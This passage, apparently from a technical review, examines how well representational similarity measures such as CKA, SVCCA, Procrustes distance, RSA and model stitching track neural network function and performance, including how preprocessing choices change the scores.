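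Their experiments also compare networks with one hidden layer that started from small or large random weights. Those that started with small weights learned features of the task, while the others stayed close to their starting state. Other research has found that these two ways of learning lead to different computations. Procrustes similarity between the two groups was nearly perfect, but MSA similarity was low compared with the variation between seeds. So networks with similar geometry can also compute differently, although the researchers chose these examples to show the advantages of their own measure.

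Architecture does constrain the computation in the state-space models. Their linear rule cannot produce the ring of stable states that a recurrent network can use to store an angle, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest that these models may remember through rotating activity instead.

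## Whether the scores follow task performance

If SVCCA and CKA measure something that matters for a task, two networks with a low similarity score should tend to differ in how well they perform it, and a change that leaves a network's abilities intact should hardly affect the score. The evidence so far is mixed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that a trained recurrent network could have a higher SVCCA score with untrained networks than with another trained one. Bo and colleagues, however, found that CKA scores between vision models agreed fairly well with the models' behaviour.

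Ding and colleagues designed a set of tests for the sensitivity and specificity of similarity measures. A measure is sensitive if its score responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if its score is unaffected by changes that do not.

### Changing seeds and deleting components

Most of the tests used BERT, a Transformer language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons each. To find out what information a layer contains, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that receives only that layer's activations.

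The specificity test compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. PWCCA did badly, placing layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Under Procrustes distance, a change in depth had a larger effect than a change in seed only when the layers were four or five apart.

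The sensitivity test deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original layer. A deletion counted as detectable once the distance between the two exceeded the usual distance between models trained with different random seeds. Using all the components of BERT's last layer, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

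| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA gives this result because it squares the variances of the components. If the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i, the largest 23 of 768 components hold 52% of the variance. When only those 23 are kept, the CKA between the reduced layer and the full one is 0.99, while the cosine version of Procrustes distance gives 0.72.

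### Rank correlations with accuracy

The specificity test assumes that the seed makes no real difference. Ding and colleagues found that it sometimes does, so they replaced the pass-or-fail tests with correlations:

1. Collect representations that vary in seed, depth or the number of deleted components.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For each representation, record its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy.
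4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger gap, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| What varies | Task that supplies the accuracy | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Layer and seed | Film reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
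| Deleted components and seed | Film reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test with antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test with numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

The scores clearly follow performance in the first three rows, but the high values in the first two come largely from depth. Probe accuracy varies a lot between layers but little between seeds, so any measure that places distant layers far apart will get a high value. Those two rows are therefore weak evidence of whether the scores can be used to distinguish a better network from a worse one.

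The misleading sentence pairs are a more demanding test. The test uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, which other researchers had fine-tuned from different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences only, and all three measures still correlated with the gap in accuracy on the misleading ones. This is good evidence that the scores can reveal a difference in ability that doesn't show up in accuracy on ordinary sentences. However, the correlation depended on the layer. For CKA it was 0.66 at layer 7 but only 0.19 at layer 12, where PWCCA still reached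 0.57.

The last two rows come from 100 smaller BERT models, covering every combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. The correlations for these models were weak, and for the test with numbers most were not statistically significant. Correlations were also weak for 100 image classifiers that differed only in seed. On photographs degraded by noise, blur or fog, the average correlation was 0.06 for both CKA and Procrustes distance. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these cases for a measure to detect the differences.

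They recommended Procrustes distance as the most consistent of the three. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the tests on ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, each trained on three image datasets, and found it less dependable. In the deletion test, Procrustes distance did better than CKA in all three transformer comparisons but worse in all three ResNet comparisons. When layer and seed varied, its correlation ranged from not significant to 0.99, while CKA's stayed between 0.86 and 0.99. How the measures rank evidently depends on the architecture and on what varies between the representations.

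### Accuracy and individual predictions

A gap in accuracy is a crude measure of how differently two networks behave. Two classifiers that each misclassify 10% of the images have no accuracy gap, but they disagree on 20% of the images if their errors never overlap. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests similarity measures against both accuracy and individual predictions.

Their benchmark covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (collections of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another). For the two tests based on predictions, they took ten models that differed only in random seed for each architecture and dataset, and compared all 45 pairs at the last hidden layer. They then correlated the similarity scores with the two models' gap in accuracy and with the average difference in the probabilities the models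 gave each class.

In three further tests, the researchers trained groups of models in different ways and checked whether scores were higher within groups than between them. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial shortcut in the input predicted the label, or how heavily the training inputs were altered. The sixth test checked whether neighbouring layers scored as more similar than distant ones.

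No measure did best throughout. Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and SVCCA did not stand out in any of the three. CKA's results also varied within the shortcut test, where it separated the groups perfectly (a score of 1.00) for one image classifier and one graph network but scored only 0.38 for BERT.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report prediction results for more of the benchmark's models. In the table, which combines both papers, a positive number means that more similar representations go with more similar performance:

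| Model and data | Accuracy gap: CKA | Accuracy gap: SVCCA | Output difference: CKA | Output difference: SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| SmolLM2 (a larger language model), film reviews | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GraphSAGE (a graph network), Flickr | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet subset | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet subset | 0.16 | 0.00 | – | – |
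| VGG-11, ImageNet subset | 0.03 | −0.04 | – | – |
| VGG-19, ImageNet subset | −0.20 | −0.30 | – | – |

The choice of criterion matters for BERT, whose CKA scores were unrelated to the gap in accuracy but moderately related to the difference in outputs. The relationship with outputs was positive in all four models for which the table has figures, while the relationship with accuracy was positive for some architectures and negative for others.

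With 45 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level. Even that threshold is too low, because each model appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Most of the correlations with accuracy for image classifiers could be due to chance. Models that differ only in seed may also have accuracies too close for any measure to rank the gaps reliably, so these results do not show that CKA would miss a large difference in ability.

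Khandait and Gerken suspected that a single layer contains too little of what distinguishes two networks. They convert each layer's centred Gram matrix into a matrix of transition probabilities for a random walk over the inputs, multiply the matrices of several layers, and compute CKA on the products. With one layer per network, the result is ordinary CKA. Using several layers raised the correlation with the accuracy gap from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.17 for ResNet-18. On Ding and colleagues' stress tests, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers.

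For the language models, layers spread across the network worked best for predicting accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for predicting outputs. The improvement depends partly on choosing layers to suit what is being predicted, but it still suggests that some of the weak correlations came from looking only at single layers rather than from CKA itself.

### Changing the score but not the function

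A score can correlate weakly with task performance because it is sensitive to changes that don't affect performance. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) proved that when a subset of the inputs moves together in activation space, CKA can change greatly even if the classes remain as easy to separate with a flat boundary. They also altered networks so that the CKA values changed while the networks' behaviour stayed nearly the same.

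A neuron that has no effect on a network's output can still lower CKA substantially. Suppose that a layer's responses to 10,000 images vary in ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and add an eleventh neuron that the next layer does not use. If this neuron responds to a random half of the images with an activation of 3.6, CKA between the original layer and the enlarged one is only about 0.7. That activation is smaller than the distance between two typical images in the original layer, which is about 4.5. If the neuron responds to just one image, its activation must be about 178 to bring CKA down to 0.7.

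Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a more general result for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are its two sets of weights. By the next-layer argument for CCA, W₂ can compensate for any invertible linear change to the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues also describe every choice of W₁ and W₂ that solves a given task as well as possible. The hidden layer can carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels it. They could therefore arrange a hidden layer's responses in the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's performance.

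Networks can also have identical hidden layers but compute different functions, as happens when they have the same W₁ but different W₂. So neither a high score nor a low one shows whether two of these networks compute the same function.

The researchers tested this with RSA and linear regression, comparing hidden layers as they moved at random through the possible solutions to a task. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, although the networks' outputs on the training data never changed. They did not test CKA, but the same argument applies because CKA also depends on the Gram matrix. The layers X = [10u₁, u₂] and Z = [u₁, 10u₂] from the earlier example can both produce the outputs u₁ and u₂ exactly, yet their CKA is 0.02.

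However, the freedom disappears if the weights have to withstand random disturbances. For suitably scaled noise in the weights, Braun and colleagues prove that the expected error grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H holds the hidden layer's responses. Take a network that has to output u₁ and u₂. With X as its hidden layer, it needs output weights of 0.1 and 1, so the sum is 101 + 1.01 = 102.01. Z gives the same total. With [u₁, u₂] as the hidden layer, both weights are 1 and the sum is only 4, which is the minimum. Every other solution that reaches the minimum is a rotation or reflection of [u₁, u₂], so all of them have the same Gram matrix and a CKA of 1 with one another.

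For these robust solutions, the task and the data completely determine the geometry. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise is enough to single them out. Ordinary training may still find them. Braun and colleagues point to evidence that gradient descent favours solutions with small weights, which would help to explain why scores follow performance as often as they do. However, their proof covers only which solutions exist, not which ones training reaches.

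They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Starting from small weights, it learned a geometry that reflected the task. The researchers then reshaped its responses to 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping its predicted digit for every training image the same. Because they had to force the network into this state, the experiment shows only that geometry can fail to reflect function in nonlinear networks, not that it usually does.

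One way to avoid the problem is to compare the information in layers instead of their geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two layers as similar if they contain the same information about the input. X and Z would then count as the same.

### High scores without the task variable

Cloos and colleagues tested whether a high score guarantees that the information needed for a task is present. They started with random numbers and used gradient descent to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they repeatedly checked how well a simple classifier could identify a variable from the monkeys' task using these numbers. In two of the five sets of recordings, the variable was whether the monkey had to attend to the colour or the motion of a field of dots.

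In one of these two sets, CKA came close to 1, but the classifier did worse on the artificial data than on the real recordings. The optimisation had reproduced the largest principal components first, and the smaller ones added little to the CKA score. Linear regression without cross-validation had the same weakness.

The researchers also looked for a score that could serve as a general threshold, and found none. They recorded the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recordings. In the other set of recordings from the colour and motion task, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For a version of Procrustes distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it was about 0.5 in that set and about 0.8 in the first. A CKA of 0.9 in one study and a Procrustes score of 0.6 in another therefore cannot be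 ranked without knowing what it takes to reach each score on that study's data.

Another comparison measured how similar recurrent networks with three architectures and three activation functions were to two of the sets of brain recordings. The choice of measure changed which networks scored as most like the brain, and even whether most of them scored better than simple baselines.

The artificial data were created only to obtain a high score and had no associated task. A network that has learned a task must represent the relevant variable somewhere, so this failure is less likely between two trained networks. The failure matters more when a model is compared with a brain, because the model may match the strongest patterns in a recording and still lack the variable under study.

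### What a linear readout can recover

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) partly defend the scores. They accept that similar geometry may imply little about function in general, and cite the recurrent networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues as an example. But they prove that CKA and CCA can be interpreted exactly in terms of what a linear readout can recover from a layer.

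A readout is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, with weights chosen to reproduce a target z that assigns a number to each input. For CKA the argument has four steps:

1. Choose the weights w that make the readout Xw agree with z as much as possible, subject to a penalty on the squared weights. The solution is proportional to Xᵀz.
2. The readout is then proportional to XXᵀz, which is Kz. For the other layer, it is Lz.
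3. The agreement between the two readouts is their dot product, zᵀKLz.
4. Averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this is proportional to Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of CKA.

Dividing the result by what each layer gets when compared with itself gives CKA. If we penalize the size of the readout instead of the size of the weights, the same steps give the mean squared canonical correlation. The weights in step 1 also point in the same direction as the first step of gradient descent starting from zero, which connects this result to Kornblith and colleagues' argument that CKA reflects what is easy to learn from a layer.

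In the example, the target u₁ + u₂ gives the readout 100u₁ + u₂ from X and u₁ + 100u₂ from Z. The cosine between these readouts is 200/10,001, or about 0.02, which equals the CKA of the two layers. For the target u₁ alone, the readouts are 100u₁ and u₁, which differ only in scale, so a later layer could recover u₁ perfectly from either X or Z. CKA is low because a penalised readout emphasises different parts of a mixed target in the two layers, even though both layers contain all the information needed to recover it.

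An average over targets can also hide a failure on the one target that matters. X and Y = [10u₁, u₃] have a CKA of 0.9999, but a task that requires reporting u₂ can be done only from X, where the signal is weak, because Y has no u₂ component. Ding and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they deleted components from BERT. Most targets in the average are also arbitrary lists of numbers that no one would train a network to produce.

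Harvey and colleagues suggest alternatives to averaging the agreement over all targets. A researcher with a particular hypothesis can compute the agreement for the relevant target, and the same framework gives the best and worst agreement over all targets of a fixed size. Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised layers guarantees a small average difference between their readouts. The reverse is guaranteed only if the two Gram matrices differ in just a few directions. This asymmetry helps explain the one-way relation between Procrustes similarity and CKA that Cloos and colleagues found.

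The defence assumes that what a linear readout can recover is a reasonable proxy for what a network does. Harvey and colleagues describe this proxy as perhaps imperfect. A network may contain information that its later layers never use, so two layers can agree on every readout while their networks behave differently.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. According to Balogh and Jelasity, Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. The researcher joins the first half of one trained network to the second half of another through a small added layer. This layer can only multiply the activations by a matrix and add constants, and the rest of both networks stays frozen. The similarity score is the accuracy of the combined network divided by that of the network that supplied the second half.

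X and Z would be equivalent under stitching, because the added layer can undo any invertible linear change. Earlier studies found that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched with little loss of accuracy, and took this as a sign that successful networks learn functionally similar representations.

Balogh and Jelasity argue that this conclusion depends on how one fits the added layer. The usual method trains it to make the combined network as accurate as possible. The alternative, direct matching, fits it by least squares to reproduce the activations that the second half would normally receive, without using any labels. They compared the two methods on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the layer-matching test first within a single network, where every layer should match itself, and then between networks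 with different seeds:

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Stitching, trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
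| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

When the added layer was trained on the task, stitching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The researchers suspected that the added layer was producing activations unlike any the second half of the network had received in training, but that still led to the right answers. They tested this by training a separate detector for each layer to recognise unfamiliar activations. In most cases the detector distinguished stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even when the combined network was highly accurate. High accuracy after stitching can therefore come from the added layer's training rather than from similarity between the networks.

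Direct matching mostly avoided this problem. When its similarity scores were high, the detectors classified the stitched activations as normal. It also did well in the repeat of Ding and colleagues' tests, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.92 when components were deleted and between 0.89 and 0.98 when layer and seed varied. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance were all less consistent across the two tests. These experiments cover only image classifiers, and the table shows that direct matching did little better than chance at finding corresponding layers in transformers with different seeds.

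Stitching that is trained on the task can still show that two layers differ. If the combined network performs badly even after the added layer is trained, then training could not find a simple linear map that makes the first representation usable by the second network.

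## How preprocessing changes the scores

Two researchers can compare the same pair of trained networks with the same measure and get different scores if they make different choices beforehand. They have to decide how much of each layer's variance to keep, whether to rescale the neurons, where in the network to read a layer and which inputs to use.

### Truncation threshold

The usual SVCCA thresholds of 95% and 99% sound close, but the last few per cent of a layer's variance usually lie along many weak directions. Take two layers of 512 neurons in which the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i². The layers have their 20 strongest patterns in common, and their weaker patterns do not correlate at all:

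| Threshold | Directions kept per layer | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1 |
| 95% | 12 | 1 |
| 99% | 54 | 0.37 |
| 99.9% | 278 | 0.07 |

Linear CKA between these layers is above 0.9999. SVCCA scores from studies with different thresholds are not comparable, and changing the threshold can reverse a ranking, as it did in the example with four inputs.

A fixed threshold could also make networks of one architecture look less alike than networks of another just because their variance is more evenly spread. If the variance falls off as 1/i instead of 1/i², a 99% threshold keeps 479 directions, and two layers that share their 20 strongest patterns score only 0.04.

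However, Kornblith and colleagues found no threshold at which SVCCA did well in the layer-matching test on convolutional networks. Linear CKA has no such setting, but RBF CKA has a bandwidth to choose. Its accuracy in the same test was 99.3% with a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median distance, and 80.6% with 0.2 times.

### Centring and standardising

SVCCA and CKA both assume centred activations, meaning that each neuron's activations average zero over the inputs used in the comparison. If a researcher subtracts each neuron's average over a whole dataset but then compares two networks only on pictures of animals, the neurons' averages on those pictures may still be far from zero. Centring the activations again on the pictures used in the comparison corrects this.

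Standardising also divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation. This has a large effect on CKA, which depends on the strength of each pattern. In the example layers X = [10u₁, u₂], Y = [10u₁, u₃] and Z = [u₁, 10u₂], standardising makes every neuron equally strong. The CKA between X and Z rises from 0.02 to 1, and the CKA between X and Y falls from 0.9999 to 0.5. Plain CCA gives the same scores, so a researcher who standardises first may lose the sensitivity to pattern strength for which they chose CKA.

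Standardising also destroys CKA's invariance to rotation. If we rotate X by 45 degrees, its neurons become (10u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (10u₁ − u₂)/√2, and CKA between X and the rotated layer is 1. Standardising gives u₁ and u₂ equal strength in X, but u₁ stays ten times as strong as u₂ in the rotated layer, because the two neurons there already have the same variance. The CKA therefore drops from 1 to 0.71.

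Standardising makes sense when the units of measurement are arbitrary, as they often are in brain recordings. In an artificial network, it discards differences in scale that training may have produced, and it gives a nearly silent neuron as much influence as a very active one.

### When normalisation decides which network wins

Several studies have reported that untrained convolutional networks match the primary visual cortex (V1) at least as well as trained ones. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026) traces one such result, from Leutenegger's earlier work, to how the brain data were normalised.

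The study compared a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained network of the same architecture, using five random seeds for each. The brain data came from two fMRI collections: THINGS, with three people and 720 pictures of objects, and the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), with eight people and 515 pictures. The similarity measure was RSA, not CKA. Its distance between two pictures was one minus the correlation between their response patterns. In the table, a positive number means that the untrained network matched V1 better:

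| Normalisation of the brain responses | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over all of a person's trials | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

In NSD, the untrained network scored higher for all eight people without normalisation, but for none of them with it. In THINGS, normalising over all trials removed only part of the untrained network's advantage. This was because each person saw all 720 pictures in a single session, and subtracting an average over many sessions did not remove that session's average response.

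The correlation between two response patterns is computed across voxels, the small volumes of tissue that fMRI measures. If every pattern contains the same strong profile of voxel averages, the distances between pictures depend mostly on how strongly each picture drives that profile. Overall response strength also dominated the networks' distance tables, especially the untrained network's. When Leutenegger removed this structure from both the brain's table and the networks', the difference in NSD fell from +0.116 to −0.009. Standardising the networks' units had a similar effect, lowering it to −0.004.

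The trained network scored higher in both collections under ridge regression, which predicts each voxel's responses from the network's activations. Ridge regression fits a separate constant for each voxel, so the shared profile cannot affect the result.

The reversal may not occur with CKA, which subtracts each voxel's average over the pictures being compared. This removes the constant profile, but changes in the profile's strength from picture to picture would remain and could still affect the score. Leutenegger did not test this.

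The effect of normalisation in NSD is well supported, because Leutenegger wrote down the prediction before downloading the unnormalised data. The comparison is weaker evidence of which network models V1 better. Under RSA, both networks reached only 10–15% of a lower estimate of the best score possible given the noise in NSD. Under ridge regression, a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than either network.

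### Reading a convolutional layer

A researcher can flatten or pool a convolutional layer. Flattening counts every filter at every position as a separate neuron, while pooling averages each filter over all positions, leaving one neuron per filter.

The difference matters when two networks agree on what is in an image but not on where it is. Suppose each network has one filter and two positions, left and right:

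| Image | Network A, left | Network A, right | Network B, left | Network B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Network A distinguishes image 1 from image 2 by position, and network B does not. With flattened activations, their CKA is 0.71. After pooling, both networks give 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1 for the four images, so their CKA rises to 1.

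Leutenegger's regression results suggest that pooling can hide differences between real networks too. In NSD, the trained network scored 0.017 higher than the untrained one when each filter was averaged over the whole image, and 0.070 higher with averages from an 8 × 8 grid.

The scores also depend on where a researcher reads the activations in networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that skip over blocks of layers. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare all the layers of one such network, ResNet-62. Activations read just after a shortcut rejoined the main path were similar to one another, while activations from inside the blocks were not. A low score between two residual networks could therefore mean only that the researcher read their activations at different points.

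### Redundant neurons

Flattening and pooling both change how many neurons carry the same information, and CKA is sensitive to that number. Suppose that a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and that m copies of one neuron replace the original. If the copies share the original's outgoing weight equally, the network computes exactly the same function. In the formula that weights each overlap by variance, one pattern now has m times its former variance and the other 99 are unchanged, so

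CKA = (m + 99) / (10 √(m² + 99))

| Copies (m) | Plain CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes, cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Plain CCA finds the same subspace however many copies of a neuron there are. CKA falls because the copied pattern dominates the second Gram matrix. Adding inputs or using debiased CKA would not prevent the drop, since it is not a sampling error. Standardising the neurons would not prevent it either, because every copy has the same variance as the original. Trained networks are unlikely to contain 100 exact copies of a neuron, but a large group of strongly correlated neurons has much the same effect.

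Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplication can drive CKA all the way to zero. They construct two networks that compute the same function from the same two patterns. One network has M copies of the first pattern and one of the second, and the other network has the reverse. The CKA between their hidden layers is

2M / (M² + 1)

which is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100, although an invertible linear map still turns one layer into the other.

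This result limits their claim that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks, because even networks that meet the conditions of their theorems can have a low raw CKA. Yamins and Nayebi show that a corrected CKA, which counts each distinct pattern the task needs once, reaches 1 for such networks, but using it requires knowing which patterns those are.

The correction builds on *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026), which studies networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of weight changes that preserve the network's function. All of these changes affect the hidden layer by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons. The Gram matrix then splits into an essential part, from the neurons needed to compute the function, and an auxiliary part, from the rest.

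Theiss and colleagues use a task called XOR, in which the network must report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random weights produced six different networks of two ReLU neurons, which fell into two families with almost uncorrelated Gram matrices. They then took a network from one family and added neurons with no influence on its output, which brought its Gram matrix close to that of the other family. They measured similarity by correlating uncentred Gram matrices, not by CKA, but the redundant-neuron example shows that CKA has the same weakness. They also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm makes the geometry unique, much as Braun and colleagues found for linear networks.

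Brain recordings raise a similar problem, since an electrode array may sample many neurons of one kind and few of another. Yamins and Nayebi consider a brain area with K patches that respond in unrelated ways and contribute equally to the area's Gram matrix. The cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of one patch and the whole area is 1/√K, or 0.2 for 25 patches. Recording more neurons from the same patch would not raise this similarity.

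### Choosing the inputs

In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured how much the choice of inputs matters for speech models. They used vowels because phoneticians know how vowels should be arranged. Each vowel has a place on a map whose axes are the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, and these resonances can be measured from a recording without using any of the models under test.

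The study covered 15 languages and 27 representations, including trained speech models, untrained networks and hand-designed descriptions of the sound spectrum. For each representation, the researchers averaged the recordings of each vowel and checked how well the distances between vowels matched the map. They mainly used RSA and repeated the main comparison with linear CKA and Procrustes distance.

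In English, which has 28 vowel categories in their data, they drew 500 random subsets of each size and compared a trained speech model with a standard set of spectral features:

| Vowels in the comparison | Average lead of the trained model | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | – |

The number of vowels hardly affected the average lead, but the choice of vowels strongly affected the lead. Two researchers who each picked five vowels at random would report leads that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the lead itself. Many sets of five vowels would put the spectral features ahead.

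As in the paper's subtitle, what you compare matters more than how you compare it for the size of the lead, but this is not always true for the ranking of models. Excluding controls such as untrained networks left 16 representations. Their rankings on two random sets of 14 English vowels had a correlation of 0.84, while their rankings under RSA and Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.64, so the measure mattered more than the vowels. With only five vowels in each set, the correlation between sets fell to 0.31, and the choice of vowels mattered more. These figures come from one language and from RSA, so they may not hold for CKA on images.

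Seemingly harmless preprocessing rules also favoured some representations over others. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. In Polish, the spectral features scored 0.047 higher than the trained model with all recordings included, but only 0.002 higher without vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds. Merging matters only if each row of the activation matrix averages several inputs. In most CKA studies each row is a single image or sentence, but researchers still have to decide which ones to include.

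### When a few inputs dominate

A handful of inputs can determine a CKA score if the network responds to them very strongly. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021) used CKA to compare all the layers within single networks. In networks that were very wide or deep relative to the amount of training data, they found a long run of consecutive layers that were all highly similar to one another. They called this the block structure and linked it to a single dominant principal component that the layers pass on.

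Their follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), traced the dominant component to a small group of images that shared a simple property, such as background colour. Both the images and their shared property could change with the random seed.

A few images with very large activations can give two otherwise unrelated layers a high CKA. Suppose each layer responds to 10,000 images along ten directions, with a variance of 1 per direction, and the two layers' responses are unrelated. Their CKA is close to 0. Now suppose ten of the images also produce an activation of about 97, roughly 30 times the typical length of a response, along one further direction in each layer. The CKA rises to 0.9. Removing those ten images, 0.1% of the total, returns it to nearly 0.

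The block structure is therefore a real property of the networks, but it is weak evidence that the layers represent most images similarly. Recomputing CKA without the inputs that produce the strongest responses would show how much a score depends on them.

### Symmetries and similarities in the inputs

Sometimes the data leave part of a network's geometry undetermined. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, illustrate this with inputs that are directions on a ring. Four ReLU neurons respond to direction x by

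hᵢ(x) = ReLU(cos(x − θᵢ))

with preferred directions θᵢ spaced 90 degrees apart. If no direction is special, nothing determines whether the neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees or 45, 135, 225 and 315. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

However, the two networks have different Gram matrices. Test inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate a different neuron in the first network, so the four response vectors are orthogonal. In the second network, each input activates two neurons and shares one with each neighbouring input. Linear CKA between the networks is 0.82 on these four inputs and 0.94 on inputs spread evenly around the whole ring, so the choice of test inputs can exaggerate the difference.

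Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a shift leaves the Gram matrix unchanged only if it acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection. They also report that training can make a network drift between equivalent arrangements, which changes its Gram matrix over time. The problem occurs in networks trained to encode images. The arrangements are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If a task gives upright images a special role, a shift can affect performance, and the measure should detect it.

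Similarity among the inputs can also raise a score. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will produce similar responses in almost any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that this makes even random networks look alike under RSA and CKA. To correct for this, they build a table of similarities between the raw inputs, use regression to remove its effect from each layer's similarity table, and compare what is left.

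In its simplest form, with centred tables, the correction works like a partial correlation. If the layers' CKA with each other is c, and their CKA with the inputs is a and b, the corrected score is

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two layers have a CKA of 0.7 with each other and each has a CKA of 0.8 with the inputs, their corrected score is only 0.17. Cui and colleagues found that the correction made it easier to detect networks with similar functions, and that the corrected scores correlated better with accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data.

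However, the correction requires choosing how to measure similarity between raw inputs. It can also remove something the networks have learned, if keeping similar inputs together is useful for the task.

### What a study should report

Other researchers can judge a similarity score only if they know how its authors arrived at it and how easily it changes. A study should state:

- **Formula and settings.** For SVCCA, these are the threshold, whether it applies to squared singular values, and how many directions each network kept. For CKA, they are the kernel, its bandwidth and whether the estimator is debiased.
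- **Centring and scaling.** The study should name the inputs over which it averaged and say whether it standardised the neurons. For brain data, Leutenegger recommends normalising within each session or over the images in the comparison.
- **Layers.** Readers need to know where in a block the activations come from, whether the researchers flattened or pooled them, and how they chose the layers. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that reporting each model at its best layer accounted for 46% of the trained models' lead over baselines with only one layer. They recommend comparing models at the same relative depth.
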